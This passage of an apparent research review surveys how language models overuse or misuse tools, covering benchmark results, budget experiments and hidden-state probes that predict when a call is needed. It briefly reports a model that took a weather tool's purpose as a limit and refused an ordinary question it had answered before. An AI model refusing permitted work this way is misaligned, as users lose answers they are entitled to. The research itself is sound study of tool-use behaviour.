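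Something other than the calls probably also lowered accuracy on AIME. DeepSeek-R1 made 0.13 calls per simple question there, so it made a call in at most 13% of its attempts. Even if every one of those calls had caused a wrong answer, its accuracy would have fallen by no more than 13 points, but it fell by 24, from 90.38% to 66.35%. GLM-4.6 lost almost 16 points with 0.07 calls per question. These figures rest on 13 and 15 questions, and the sorting accounts for some of the fall.

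Merely having a tool may change how a model answers. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects for *When Tools Get in the Way* and paired each subject with a tool that could not answer them. For instance, a model with a tool for looking up the current weather had to name the layer of the atmosphere that contains most weather. Six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without tools, but only 63.5% with the tool available.

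Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in 7.8% of the trials. When asked about an anemometer, which it had identified correctly before, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss. The effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 Fast called the tool in 16% of trials and answered every question correctly. Llama 3.3 70B called it in 76% and fell to 38.0%, so the calls themselves probably caused a larger share of its drop than of Gemini's.

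A gate that stopped needless calls would not help Flash-Lite, which seldom made any. Removing the tool from the prompt would help. A short instruction that tools are optional and don't limit the model's general knowledge also helped, raising Flash-Lite's accuracy to 64.4% and Llama's from 38.0% to 83.6%. But on questions that needed the tool, the instruction reduced GPT-OSS 20B's use of it from 94.4% to 72.4%, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%.

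Paturi and colleagues chose tools that could not produce the answer, whereas a Python interpreter can do the arithmetic in GSM8K. Their result therefore doesn't prove that the same thing happened to Zeng and colleagues' models. Separating the two explanations would require a third condition, in which the model sees the tool but software blocks every call.

### Do models misjudge what they know?

Zeng and colleagues propose two causes for the needless calls. The first is that models underestimate their own knowledge, an error the researchers call a "knowledge epistemic illusion". To test this, they had a model answer each question from GSM8K and AIME 1,024 times without tools, and used the share of correct answers to gauge how well the model knew the material. They then grouped the questions by this share and measured how often the model called the interpreter in each group.

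The researchers found that models did not consistently make fewer calls on questions they nearly always got right, as they would if they judged their knowledge well. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions that it solved more than 90% of the time, though the paper's GSM8K experiment gives a much lower figure for this model, 0.56 calls per simple question. The interpreter helped Qwen3-8B most where the model's unaided success rate was between 20% and 40%, and began to hurt above about 80%. Below 20%, where they most needed help, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call.

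The experiment shows that models' calls do not match what they know, but it does not show that a false belief is the reason. A model might have accurate information about its own ability and fail to use it. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in a different paper whose title also begins *To Call or Not to Call*, propose that models have a built-in bias towards calling. They tested six models on the When2Call benchmark and found them much better at making necessary calls than at avoiding unnecessary ones. In their account, a model will still make a call when its internal signals for and against it are equally strong.

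To correct the supposed illusion, Zeng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the preferred response in each pair more likely. They ran 1,024 attempts at each GSM8K training question and paired attempts that used few calls, such as none or one, with attempts that used many, treating those with few calls as preferred.

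The widely quoted 82.8% reduction applies to only one model, ReTool-32B, which made 2.56 fewer calls per question. Qwen3-8B made 0.52 fewer, a reduction of 22.7%. The paper reports that average accuracy rose by 3% for ReTool and 1% for Qwen.

On GSM8K alone, the training raised ReTool's accuracy with the interpreter from 87.26% to 94.16%. Before training, the same model had solved about 95% of the questions without any tool. The training therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost by using the interpreter, but on this test removing the interpreter would have done as well. That would not work on AIME, where the paper's figures imply that ReTool solved about 18% of the questions without the tool and 33% with it. On the 2025 AIME questions, Qwen3-8B's calls increased after training from 1.2 to 1.5 per question, and its accuracy rose from 26.7% to 33.3%. The gain is two more correct answers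 out of 30, but an increase in both calls and accuracy is at least what one would want on hard problems.

### Rewards that leave out the cost of a call

The second proposed cause is how developers train models to use tools. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, and software rewards it for each correct final answer. The reward usually does not depend on how many calls the model made.

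Zeng and colleagues express the choice as an inequality. Let R be the reward for a correct answer and λ the price of one unit of cost, such as a call. A call is worth making when

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ / R) × (cost with tool − cost without tool).

If the reward doesn't penalize calls, λ is zero and so is the right-hand side. Any increase in the chance of a correct answer, however small, then justifies a call, so habitual calling is a sensible strategy for a model trained under such a reward. The inequality does not explain calls that lower accuracy, because they make the left-hand side negative, and the model should then not call even when λ is zero. Those calls would need a different explanation, such as misplaced trust in the tool.

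The researchers checked the idea by training Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with rewards only for correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter (7B) model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per AIME problem. All three models ended up making more calls than the researchers' estimate of the maximum a correct solution should need. Training also raised the 7B model's accuracy from 60.71% to 92.34% on GSM8K and from 2.92% to 23.33% on the 2025 AIME questions. Some of the added calls presumably contributed to that improvement, so the whole increase can't be counted as overuse.

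The second remedy subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward of 1 for a correct answer and left the reward for a wrong answer at −1. A correct answer with three calls earned 0.85, and one with the maximum of 16 calls earned 0.2. A correct answer therefore always earned a higher reward than a wrong one.

After this training, the 7B model made 66.7% fewer calls per question (1.7, down from 5.1) and the 32B model made 60.7% fewer (1.1, down from 2.8), averaged over GSM8K and two years of AIME. Zeng and colleagues describe these as cuts in unnecessary calls, but the figures include all calls, whether necessary or not. The clearest cut in unnecessary calls was on GSM8K, where the 7B model went from 2.2 calls to 0.3 with no loss of accuracy. On the 2024 AIME questions, its calls fell from 4.5 to 2.3 and its accuracy fell from 40.00% to 35.83%. That test has only 30 questions, so the drop may be chance,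 but the penalty may also have removed some useful calls. Average accuracy over the three tests fell by 1.1 points for the 7B model and rose by 0.9 for the 32B model.

### From arithmetic to search

Mathematics is a convenient subject for these experiments because the answers are easy to check and don't change. It is also unusual because a model can often solve the problem without the tool, whereas it can't work out a fact it doesn't know, such as who won yesterday's election. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their findings, which all come from Python and mathematics, may not extend to search engines or other APIs.

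*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without a search of Wikipedia on 1,188 questions, half of them answerable and half not. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" has no answer because it rests on a false premise, and a good response points this out.

Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, models correctly declined to answer 47.7% of the time with search, down from 54.7% without it. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight models lost about 2.5 percentage points on average. The increase in tokens used per correct response, with an amount added for each search, was more consistent across models, and the total roughly doubled on average.

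Xie and colleagues also varied the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make, from none to 19. The first search greatly improved accuracy on answerable questions. Accuracy peaked at around seven searches and then levelled off, while correct refusals kept declining and the cost kept rising. Extra searches, like extra Python calls, can therefore be wasteful and make answers worse. But the study did not separate answerable questions whose answers the model already knew from those it had to look up, so it doesn't show that search lowers accuracy on familiar facts the way Python seemed to on simple maths problems.

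### Removable calls in longer tasks

In a long task, the model usually needs some calls, so comparing runs with and without tools says little about each one. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, instead examined calls one at a time. They collected 221 trajectories, or complete records of an agent's work on a task, from Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that can take many steps and several tools. (The diagnosis served as groundwork for a method of training agents to make fewer calls.)

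A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged the trajectories and marked each call that the agent could have left out or merged with a neighbouring one. It found at least one such call in 183 of the 221 trajectories (82.8%). The rate was 85.7% for the smaller agent model and 80.2% for the larger, so greater ability made little difference. The 183 trajectories contained 5.7 removable calls on average.

Ye and colleagues also report that 68.0% of all calls were removable. According to the paper's appendix, this figure covers all 221 trajectories, including the 38 without a removable call. Because it is a share of calls, long trajectories affect it more than short ones. In a separate test of the 9B model, the judge marked 61.0% of calls as removable. In that test, 15.6% of the runs reached the 20-call limit, and these runs made more than a third of all the calls. Almost all of these runs ended in a wrong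 answer. The typical run therefore wasted a smaller share of its calls than either percentage.

The researchers distinguish three forms of redundancy, which can occur in the same trajectory. The percentages in the table refer to the 183 trajectories with removable calls.

| Form | What happens | Share of trajectories | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | The agent searches aimlessly, confirms a settled fact again, or spreads one lookup over several calls | 90.7% | 42.2% |
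| Repeated call | The agent makes nearly the same call again and gets nearly the same result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Evidence gap | A useful lead appears, and the agent ignores it and searches elsewhere | 41.5% | 73.7% |

In one run, the 27B model found the trial it was looking for with its first search and fetched the page with its second call. Seven of the next nine calls searched for the same trial again. The model answered correctly after 15 calls, so the extra calls only wasted time and tokens. The 9B model did worse on a question about country statistics. Six different searches returned a link to a World Bank table with the relevant figures, but the model never opened it. It used all 20 calls, only five of which advanced the task, and gave no answer.

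The most common form of redundancy was thus the one least associated with wrong answers. These associations do not show that repeated calls and ignored leads cause errors, because harder questions can lead to more of all three. In the World Bank example, however, the agent failed because it did not make one particular call it needed. Removing the 15 useless calls would have made the run cheaper but would not have given the model the table.

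"Removable" is also a looser standard than the one in *SMART*. If an agent splits one lookup into three calls, two of them are removable, even though the agent did not know the answer beforehand. Hindsight inflates the count too, since a search that finds nothing looks pointless afterwards even if it was reasonable to try. In the separate test of the 9B model, the judge had the whole trajectory and the correct answer when it labelled the calls, while the agent had neither when it chose its next call.

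All these figures depend on the judge, and Ye and colleagues could check it against a fixed rule for only one of the three forms. Their rule flags a call as a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call, with closely matching arguments and results. The rule flagged 1,307 of 7,964 calls, and the judge had marked 99.8% of the flagged calls as removable. However, repeats are the easiest kind of redundancy to recognise, so this agreement is weak evidence that the judge can distinguish an aimless search from a sensible one that failed.

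## Judging each call by need, benefit and cost

Comparing a model's answers with and without a tool shows how much each call helped, but only after the call has been made. Wu and colleagues made this comparison for thousands of questions, then asked whether anything could predict the result before the call.

### Need, utility and affordability

Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1. A question has *true need* if the model's answer without the tool falls short of the top band, which runs from 0.9 to 1. The *true utility* of a call on question x is the difference the tool makes:

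utility(x) = score with the tool − score without the tool.

A call with negative utility is a degrading call. Need and utility often go together, but a call can be needed and still have no utility, as when a model knows nothing about an obscure village and finds nothing when it searches.

*Affordability* applies when the agent may make at most K calls over a whole set of questions. The best plan is to rank the questions by utility and make calls for the top K, skipping any with zero or negative utility. Suppose five questions have utilities of 0, −0.2, +0.6, +0.3 and +0.1, and the agent may make two calls. The best choice is the third and fourth questions, for a total gain of 0.9. An agent that makes calls for the first two questions uses up its budget and loses 0.2. With five calls allowed, the best plan still makes only three, for a gain of 1.0, while calling for every question gains 0.8.

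Nobody can deploy this best plan, because it depends on hindsight. Working out a call's utility requires making the call and grading both answers. By then the agent has spent the money, and anyone who can grade the answers already knows the correct one. When questions arrive one at a time, the agent also has to budget its calls without seeing later questions. In the example, an agent that reaches the third question doesn't know whether the fourth or fifth would be a better use of its last call.

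### Seven models, two tools and six tasks

Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The models could use a web search on three of the tasks and a calculator on three others.

| Task | Tool | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Search | Write a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations |
| InVivoQuery | Search | Answer 500 questions from real users, half of which had originally triggered a search |
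| BFCL | Search | Answer 314 short factual questions, taken from 100 multi-step questions in BFCL version 4 |
| GSM-Hard | Calculator | Solve word problems that also require reasoning |
| Multiplication | Calculator | Multiply two numbers |
| Large-digit multiplication | Calculator | Multiply two longer numbers |

Each model did every task with no tool, with a call on every question, and with a free choice of whether to call. In the free-choice condition, the model decided first, and if it declined to call, the software then sent it the question with no mention of a tool. This matters because Paturi and colleagues found that the mere presence of a tool in the prompt can stop a model from answering.

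For the first two tasks, one language model split each answer into separate claims and another checked them against the web. The score was the share of correct claims. The other four tasks had fixed answers, so each response scored 0 or 1.

### What search added and what it took away

The table shows average scores on the entity task, with the percentage of questions on which the model searched in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from the others. The total gain from helpful searches is the optimum minus the score without search, and the total loss from degrading searches is the optimum minus the score with constant searching.

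| Model | No search | Always search | Own decision | Optimum | Added | Taken away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
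| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) | 0.25 | 0.13 |

(The paper's tables disagree about some of the call counts. Another of them has Mistral making 172 searches for the same score of 0.70.)

Search improved many of GPT-5.5's answers but worsened others by nearly as much, so the average rose only from 0.85 to 0.86. When it decided for itself when to search, GPT-5.5 searched about as often as was optimal, but on the wrong questions, and gained nothing. The open models knew less, so search helped them far more than it hurt. For most of them, searching every time worked at least as well as making their own decisions.

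The optimum is probably higher than a perfect controller could achieve. It takes the better of two scores for each question, and both scores depend partly on luck because the model's wording and the judge's strictness vary. Running GPT-5.5 twice without search and keeping the better score for each question would probably also have beaten a single run. Chance may therefore explain some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94, and some of the damage attributed to search.

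Whether searching helped varied from task to task. On the BFCL questions, constant searching lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.65 to 0.57, while every open model improved greatly. On InVivoQuery, it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.53 to 0.45. Neither of these two models would have done best on every task by always searching or by never searching.

### How a search spoils a good answer

Wu and colleagues also sorted the entity answers into low (0.1 or less), middle and high (0.9 or more) bands and counted how many changed bands. In the first version of the paper, search made 34% of GPT-OSS-120B's high-band answers worse and improved 51% of its weaker answers.

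For one entity, "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the colour when it answered without search, and the judge accepted every claim. The search results were about a women's football team in New Jersey and Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. With these results, the model wrote about the two teams instead, a subject on which it was less accurate, and scored 0.58.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes two other ways to reach the same result. In one, the model has the correct identifier in memory, but a search returns a different one and the model uses that instead. In the other, the search finds nothing and the model gives an empty answer, when it might have answered correctly from memory. A search that finds nothing can therefore make the answer worse as well as waste a call.

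The search engine doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Wu and colleagues replaced Google with three other search services, GPT-OSS-120B's scores with constant searching stayed between 0.75 and 0.78, below the optimum with all three. Search harmed other qualities of the answers less than it harmed accuracy. Of the answers a judge had rated fully complete without search, 11.4% became less complete with it, and 8.5% of the fully relevant ones became less relevant.

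A calculator returns the right result if the model enters the right expression, so any errors come from how the model uses it. On ordinary multiplication, GPT-OSS-120B got 90% of the problems right alone and 100% with the calculator. It called the calculator on 61% of the problems when only 10% required it, so most of its calls were unnecessary, but they didn't make its answers worse. With the same calculator, Llama3.2-3B got 166 problems wrong that it had got right alone, and corrected none of its errors. On the larger numbers, it got all 1,000 problems wrong both with and without the calculator. It either used the calculator incorrectly or failed to carry the result into its answer.

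Utility measured this way depends on both what the tool returns and how well the model handles it. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) divides the difference into the loss from writing in the call format, the overhead of the tool-use procedure, and the gain from running the tool. It finds that many apparent gains are on questions the model could already solve by reasoning alone, so they may not make up for the failures the procedure introduces.

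### Models' own judgement of need

Wu and colleagues asked models in three ways whether they needed help, with questions such as "Do you know the answer to the question?" They compared the replies with the calls that the same models made when calling was optional. The replies usually matched the calls, but small changes in wording changed how much help a model reported needing.

On the multiplication problems, GPT-5.5 made many calls even though, when asked separately, it reported that it didn't need help. Zeng and colleagues' proposal that models overuse tools because they underestimate their own knowledge can't explain these calls, at least if the report reflects what guides the model's behaviour.

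GPT-OSS-120B also chose poorly when to search. In the test with Perplexity as the search service, searching would have moved 173 of the model's 500 entity answers to a higher band, but it searched for only 79 of these and missed the other 94. It also made 65 searches that brought no such improvement. A controller that could only block calls might have prevented those 65 searches, but it could not have added the 94 missed ones, which were the larger loss.

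### Stated budgets

For the affordability tests, the researchers gave the models an imaginary $10,000 to spend over 500 questions and varied the price of a call. At $25 a call, for instance, a model could search on 400 of the questions, and at $50 on 200. The prompt included the price and the number of questions answered and calls made so far. One version also included the number of calls remaining, while in the other the model had to work that out.

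Most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they still systematically overspent. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT often exceeded it even at prices above $50, when the prompt stated how many calls they had left. When the models had to calculate that number themselves, none of them controlled how many calls it made.

The models also used their calls on the wrong questions. When allowed only one call, some models used it on the question where it helped most, but their choices got worse as the number of permitted calls grew. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because calculating the optimum requires knowing all 500 questions in advance. The researchers also counted only a model's first K calls, so a model that made too many calls early got no credit for better choices later.

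Most models gained slightly more from the tool when the prompt left out the cost, and Mistral and Llama gained substantially more. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) proposes a small module that shows the agent at every turn how many calls it has used and has left, with advice on how to use the rest. Wu and colleagues' more explicit prompt gave similar figures and models still overspent, which is evidence for enforcing limits in software rather than only stating them in a prompt.

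Larger and newer models have a related weakness on longer tasks. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, working without a budget limit on box-pushing puzzles, searches, software repair and warehouse management. They then replayed each record to the same model, stopping after every turn to ask how much more the task would cost. The model had to give a range or say that it could not finish within the budget.

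In all 20 pairings of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that failed, they still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget. Models that succeeded more often did not necessarily estimate cost better. On the search tasks, Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 75.8%, but its estimated ranges contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 71.1% of the time, and its ranges contained the true cost 36.5% of the time.

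Late warnings can still be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run once the model declared it impossible would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs. It would also stop some runs that were going to succeed, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They asked for the estimates in replays because asking during a run uses additional tokens, as it would in a live system.

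Poor budgeting only partly explains why agents with limited resources do badly. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports that some current agents fail to manage a stated token budget, but that most still fell short when the researchers let them exceed it.

### Predicting need from the hidden state

Because the models' own decisions were unreliable, Wu and colleagues trained a separate predictor, called a *latent need estimator*, for each open model. This probe is a small neural network that reads the final layer's hidden state at the end of the question and outputs the probability that the question has true need. GPT-5.5 has no estimator because OpenAI does not release its hidden states. The probe for the When2Tool benchmark uses a similar idea.

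The researchers divided each task's questions into five parts and tested the estimator on each part after training it on the other four. Without a budget, the model called the tool on every question where the estimator predicted a need. With a budget, the software ranked those questions by predicted need and allowed calls on the top K.

One way to test a predictor of need is to pair a question where the model needs the call with one where it doesn't, and count how often the predictor scores the first higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the entity task, the predictors for GPT-OSS-120B and the two Qwen models were right 78% to 80% of the time, and Llama's was right 65% of the time. Mistral's was right 54.5% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

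The table shows some of the best and worst effects on the final scores. "Never calling" is the score with no tool at all.

| Model and task | Calls allowed | Own decision | Need estimator | Never calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, multiplication | 40% | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Gemma3-27B, multiplication | 40% | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BFCL | 80% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, entity | 20% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
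| Mistral3.1-24B, entity | No limit | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, InVivoQuery | No limit | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Mistral3.1-24B, BFCL | No limit | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Mistral3.1-24B, GSM-Hard | No limit | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Llama3.2-3B, GSM-Hard | No limit | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The result in the first row is close to ideal. Qwen got 42% of the products right without the calculator, so calls on 40% of the problems could raise its accuracy to at most 82%, which the estimator reached. When Qwen chose when to call, it tried to use the calculator for nearly every product and ran out of calls before reaching many of those it could not compute.

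Mistral's gain on the entity task looks just as good, but it came from making more calls, with no sign that the estimator picked the right ones. Without the estimator, the model never searched. With it, the model searched on 73% of the entities. Since search raised Mistral's average from 0.70 to 0.83, searching on a random 73% would also have produced a score of about 0.79.

On GSM-Hard, the estimator lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. Answers on this task are either right or wrong, so a call can't lower the score on a problem that Mistral would have got wrong anyway. The loss must have come from problems that Mistral could solve alone but that the estimator marked as needing help. Those mistakes would only have been wasteful with a model that used the calculator well. Mistral used it badly (its score fell to 0.28 when it had to call every time), so they led to degrading calls. Llama's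 score on the same task rose from 0.02 to 0.10, but it would have scored 0.18 without the calculator.

The five tasks other than large-digit multiplication give 30 pairings of an open model with a task. With no limit on calls, the estimator scored higher than the model in 12 pairings, the same in four and lower in 14. With calls limited to 40% of the questions, it scored higher in 19, the same in four and lower in seven. So the estimator was mainly useful when calls were limited.

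Some of that advantage comes from the test's design. The estimator ranked all the questions before allotting any calls, whereas the model's calls counted in the order it made them. A company that processes 500 queries overnight could also rank them first, but an agent that answers users as they arrive would have to set a minimum score for a call, and might run out of calls early or finish with some unused.

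### Why benefit is harder to predict than need

Mistral's results show that need alone is not enough to judge a call, so Wu and colleagues also trained *latent utility estimators* to predict whether a call would improve the answer. One version used the model's hidden state after the question alone, and the other used it after the question and a description of the tool.

Neither version worked consistently. On the BFCL questions, Qwen3-30B-IT scored 0.74 with the first version, which had it search on 94% of them. Adding the tool's description cut the searches to 5% and the score to 0.34, barely above the 0.31 it got with no search. For GPT-OSS-120B on InVivoQuery, the first version allowed a search on 99% of the questions and the score fell from 0.53 to 0.46, so it failed to predict that searching would lower the score.

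A call's utility is hard to predict because it depends on what happens after the call is made. The model's hidden state may contain traces of whether it knows what "Sky Blue" means, but whether a search for the phrase returns a colour or a football club depends on the search engine and the web that day. Utility also depends on how the model uses the results. A fixed description of the tool is the same for every question, so it offers little help in telling a good search from a bad one.

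A controller could let each call run and then decide whether the model should use the result. That might prevent some degraded answers, but it wouldn't reduce the number of calls, and any changes a tool makes would already have happened.

### How far the measurements reach

The scores for the first two tasks depend on the automatic judge. Three people checked its verdicts on 100 responses and agreed with 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts. Wu and colleagues warn against relying heavily on these figures, because the checkers accepted nearly all the verdicts and the third agreed with the other two hardly more often than expected by chance.

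The judge's instructions may also favour search. The judge checked claims on the web and had to mark any it was uncertain about as incorrect. It would therefore count a true statement from the model's memory as an error if no web page confirmed it, but could easily confirm a statement copied from a search result. If the instructions do favour search, the reported number of degrading searches is too low.

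The experiments used short, separate questions, and a search returned at most five titles with brief extracts. In a long task, the hidden state would also reflect earlier results and half-finished work, so an estimator trained on single questions might not work as well there. The researchers read the hidden state only from the final layer, and another layer might give better predictions. In the first version of the paper, they tried many layers and reported the best one, which tends to overstate a method's performance. The revised results are more trustworthy because they fixed the layer in advance.

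All calls in the budget tests have the same cost, and neither a search nor a calculator changes anything outside the model. If the same formula were applied to an agent that can delete files, it would approve any deletion that raised the expected score, unless someone added the possible damage to the call's cost. Wu and colleagues have released four of the benchmark sets, but not InVivoQuery, where search most clearly hurt GPT-OSS-120B's performance.

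## Steering the decision from the model's hidden state

Wu and colleagues used their latent need estimator to decide directly which questions would trigger a call. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a similar probe but used it less directly, to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. They compared this with two simpler methods, telling the agent to make fewer calls and asking it to think before each one.

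### The When2Tool benchmark

The comparison needed tasks that differ in whether a call is worth making, so the researchers built a benchmark called When2Tool. It has 18 environments, each a type of task with its own simulated tools. The environments cover three reasons for needing a tool, and each has easy, medium and hard tasks.

| Reason for needing a tool | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
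| Scale: the calculation may be too large | 20 + 20 | (39,006,255,142 × 342,002,902,703) − 702,386,298 |
| Knowledge: the model may not know the fact | The year humans first landed on the Moon | The year of the Accord of Velmorath, an event the researchers invented |
| Reliable execution: the model may lose track of the steps | The output of `print(len('hello'))` | The number of steps a short program takes to get from 27 to 1 by halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 |

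Three of the environments have three steps in sequence, and each step needs the result of the previous one. The main results come from 2,250 test tasks in the other 15 environments.

Without tools, the six open models in the study solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. A task that is easy for most models may be hard for a small one, however. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 37.0% of the easy tasks without tools, so it probably needed many of the 864 calls it made on 750 of them, though Sun and colleagues present these calls as overuse. Llama-3.3-70B is a better example of overuse, because it solved about three quarters of the easy tasks without tools yet made 1,482 calls on the same 750.

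### What it costs to tell a model to save calls

Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed little. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly saved an average of 0.46 calls per task, but accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues measure this trade-off as the *accuracy cost per saved call*, which is the points of accuracy lost divided by the calls saved per task. On medium tasks, the instruction lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 20.7 points and saved 0.86 calls per task. The ratio was about 24, meaning the model gave about 24 fewer correct answers for every 100 calls it saved. The ratio was 17.3 on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones.

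Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a call removed from a hard task is more likely to have been necessary. A good controller would therefore keep most calls on hard tasks. Averaged over the six models, the instruction removed 0.55 calls per easy task but also 0.35 per hard task.

The same instruction also had very different effects on different models. Qwen3-4B cut its calls from 2,118 to 484 and lost 18.5 points of accuracy. Both Llama models cut their calls by more than a fifth and became slightly more accurate. A developer would have to test the wording on each model, and would have no setting to adjust if it cut too few calls or too many.

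Asking the model to reason about whether it needed a tool worked fairly well on Qwen3-14B, where calls fell by 28% and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.0%. On Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. The model described its intended calls but never wrote a valid one, so it did every task without tools. The drop came from this formatting failure and is little evidence of how well the model judged its need for tools.

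### An earlier probe: MeCo

*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues at Huawei, 2025) describes MeCo, an earlier attempt to use the model's hidden state to correct its decisions about whether to call a tool. MeCo asks the model whether it needs a tool, and a probe reads the hidden state at the first word of the reply, "Yes" or "No". To build the probe, the researchers ran the same questions and answers under contrasting instructions and found the main direction in which the hidden states differed. MeCo uses one threshold for "Yes" and another for "No" to separate answers that are probably right from ones that are probably wrong.

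With a short prompt, MeCo raised Llama-3-8B's share of correct decisions on the Metatool benchmark from 58.3% to 74.0%. When the prompt also explained why a model might need tools and gave five examples, the share rose only from 61.9% to 65.0%. The benchmark used the same labels for every model, regardless of ability. Li and colleagues scored only the decisions, so their results don't show whether better decisions led to better answers.

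### How Probe-and-Prefill works

Sun and colleagues had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools and labelled a task 0 if that model succeeded and 1 if it failed. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, in every layer, and trained a linear probe on these numbers. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers, using learned weights, and converts it into a probability p that the model needs a tool. Training the probe takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

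For a new task, the software compares p with a threshold τ chosen by the developer. If p is below τ, it starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there. With p at 0.4, for example, a threshold of 0.3 recommends a call and a threshold of 0.5 recommends a direct answer, so raising the threshold saves more calls. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite direction, but its results agree with this one.)

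The model can still do the opposite of what the opening sentence suggests. A stricter version forces the reply to begin in the format of either a final answer or a tool call. In both versions, the probe adds less than a millisecond per task because the model already computes the hidden state.

The researchers tested the probe with the same pairwise comparison as Wu and colleagues, counting how often it scores a task that needs the tool above one that doesn't. This measure, usually called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on the six models, well above the estimators on Wu and colleagues' entity task.

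### Fewer calls, and mostly the right ones

The table compares accuracy with no special instruction, with the instruction to use tools sparingly, and with Probe-and-Prefill at a threshold of 0.5. The last two columns give total calls on the 2,250 tasks.

| Model | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, "sparingly" | Accuracy, probe | Calls, default | Calls, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 70.2% | 88.3% | 2,709 | 2,128 |
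| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 70.7% | 88.5% | 2,118 | 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 77.3% | 92.4% | 2,211 | 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.1% | 2,404 | 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 81.4% | 69.7% | 3,708 | 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% | 4,377 | 2,871 |

On average, the probe cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. It was more selective than the instruction, removing 0.66 calls per easy task and 0.24 per hard task. The accuracy loss per removed call was 1.6 on easy tasks and 3.4 on hard ones, compared with 11.3 and 31.5 for the instruction.

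These averages describe the Qwen models well, but the two Llama models deviate from the averages in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, and it did clearly better with the instruction to use tools sparingly, which gave 81.4% accuracy with 2,868 calls. Even at a threshold of 0.1, the probe gave only 69.2% with 3,027 calls.

Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2 points, but the probe's predictions can't explain much of that. The model's accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and its calls hardly changed, so the choice of sentence to start its reply had little effect. Starting the reply with either sentence may have helped. When the stricter version made the model follow the probe at a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy fell to 56.0%.

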